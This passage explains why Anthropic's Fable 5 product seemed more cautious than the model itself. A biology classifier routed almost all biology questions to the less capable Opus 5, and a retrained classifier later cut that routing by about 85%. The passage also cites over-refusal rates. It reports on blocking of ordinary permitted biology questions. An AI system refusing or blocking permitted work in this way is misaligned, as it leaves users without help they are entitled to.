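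A product can be much more cautious than its underlying model, as Fable 5 shows. When Anthropic released the model, it reported very low over-refusal on subjects covered by its usage policy, but users with biology questions ran into constant blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately launched Fable 5 behind a classifier that caught almost all biology questions and sent them to Opus 5, a less capable model.

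In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained it. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the other model. This drop came from the change to the classifier, not from further training of Fable 5, though to users it could look as if the model itself had become less cautious.

The card for Fable 5.1 describes pretraining followed by further training towards Anthropic's written values for Claude. It doesn't state whether the company started from Fable 5's weights, the same base model or a new one, and the similar names don't show which. Even if Fable 5.1 continued from Fable 5, the older model refused only 0.01% of these prompts without a system prompt, so on this measure later training had almost no caution to remove.
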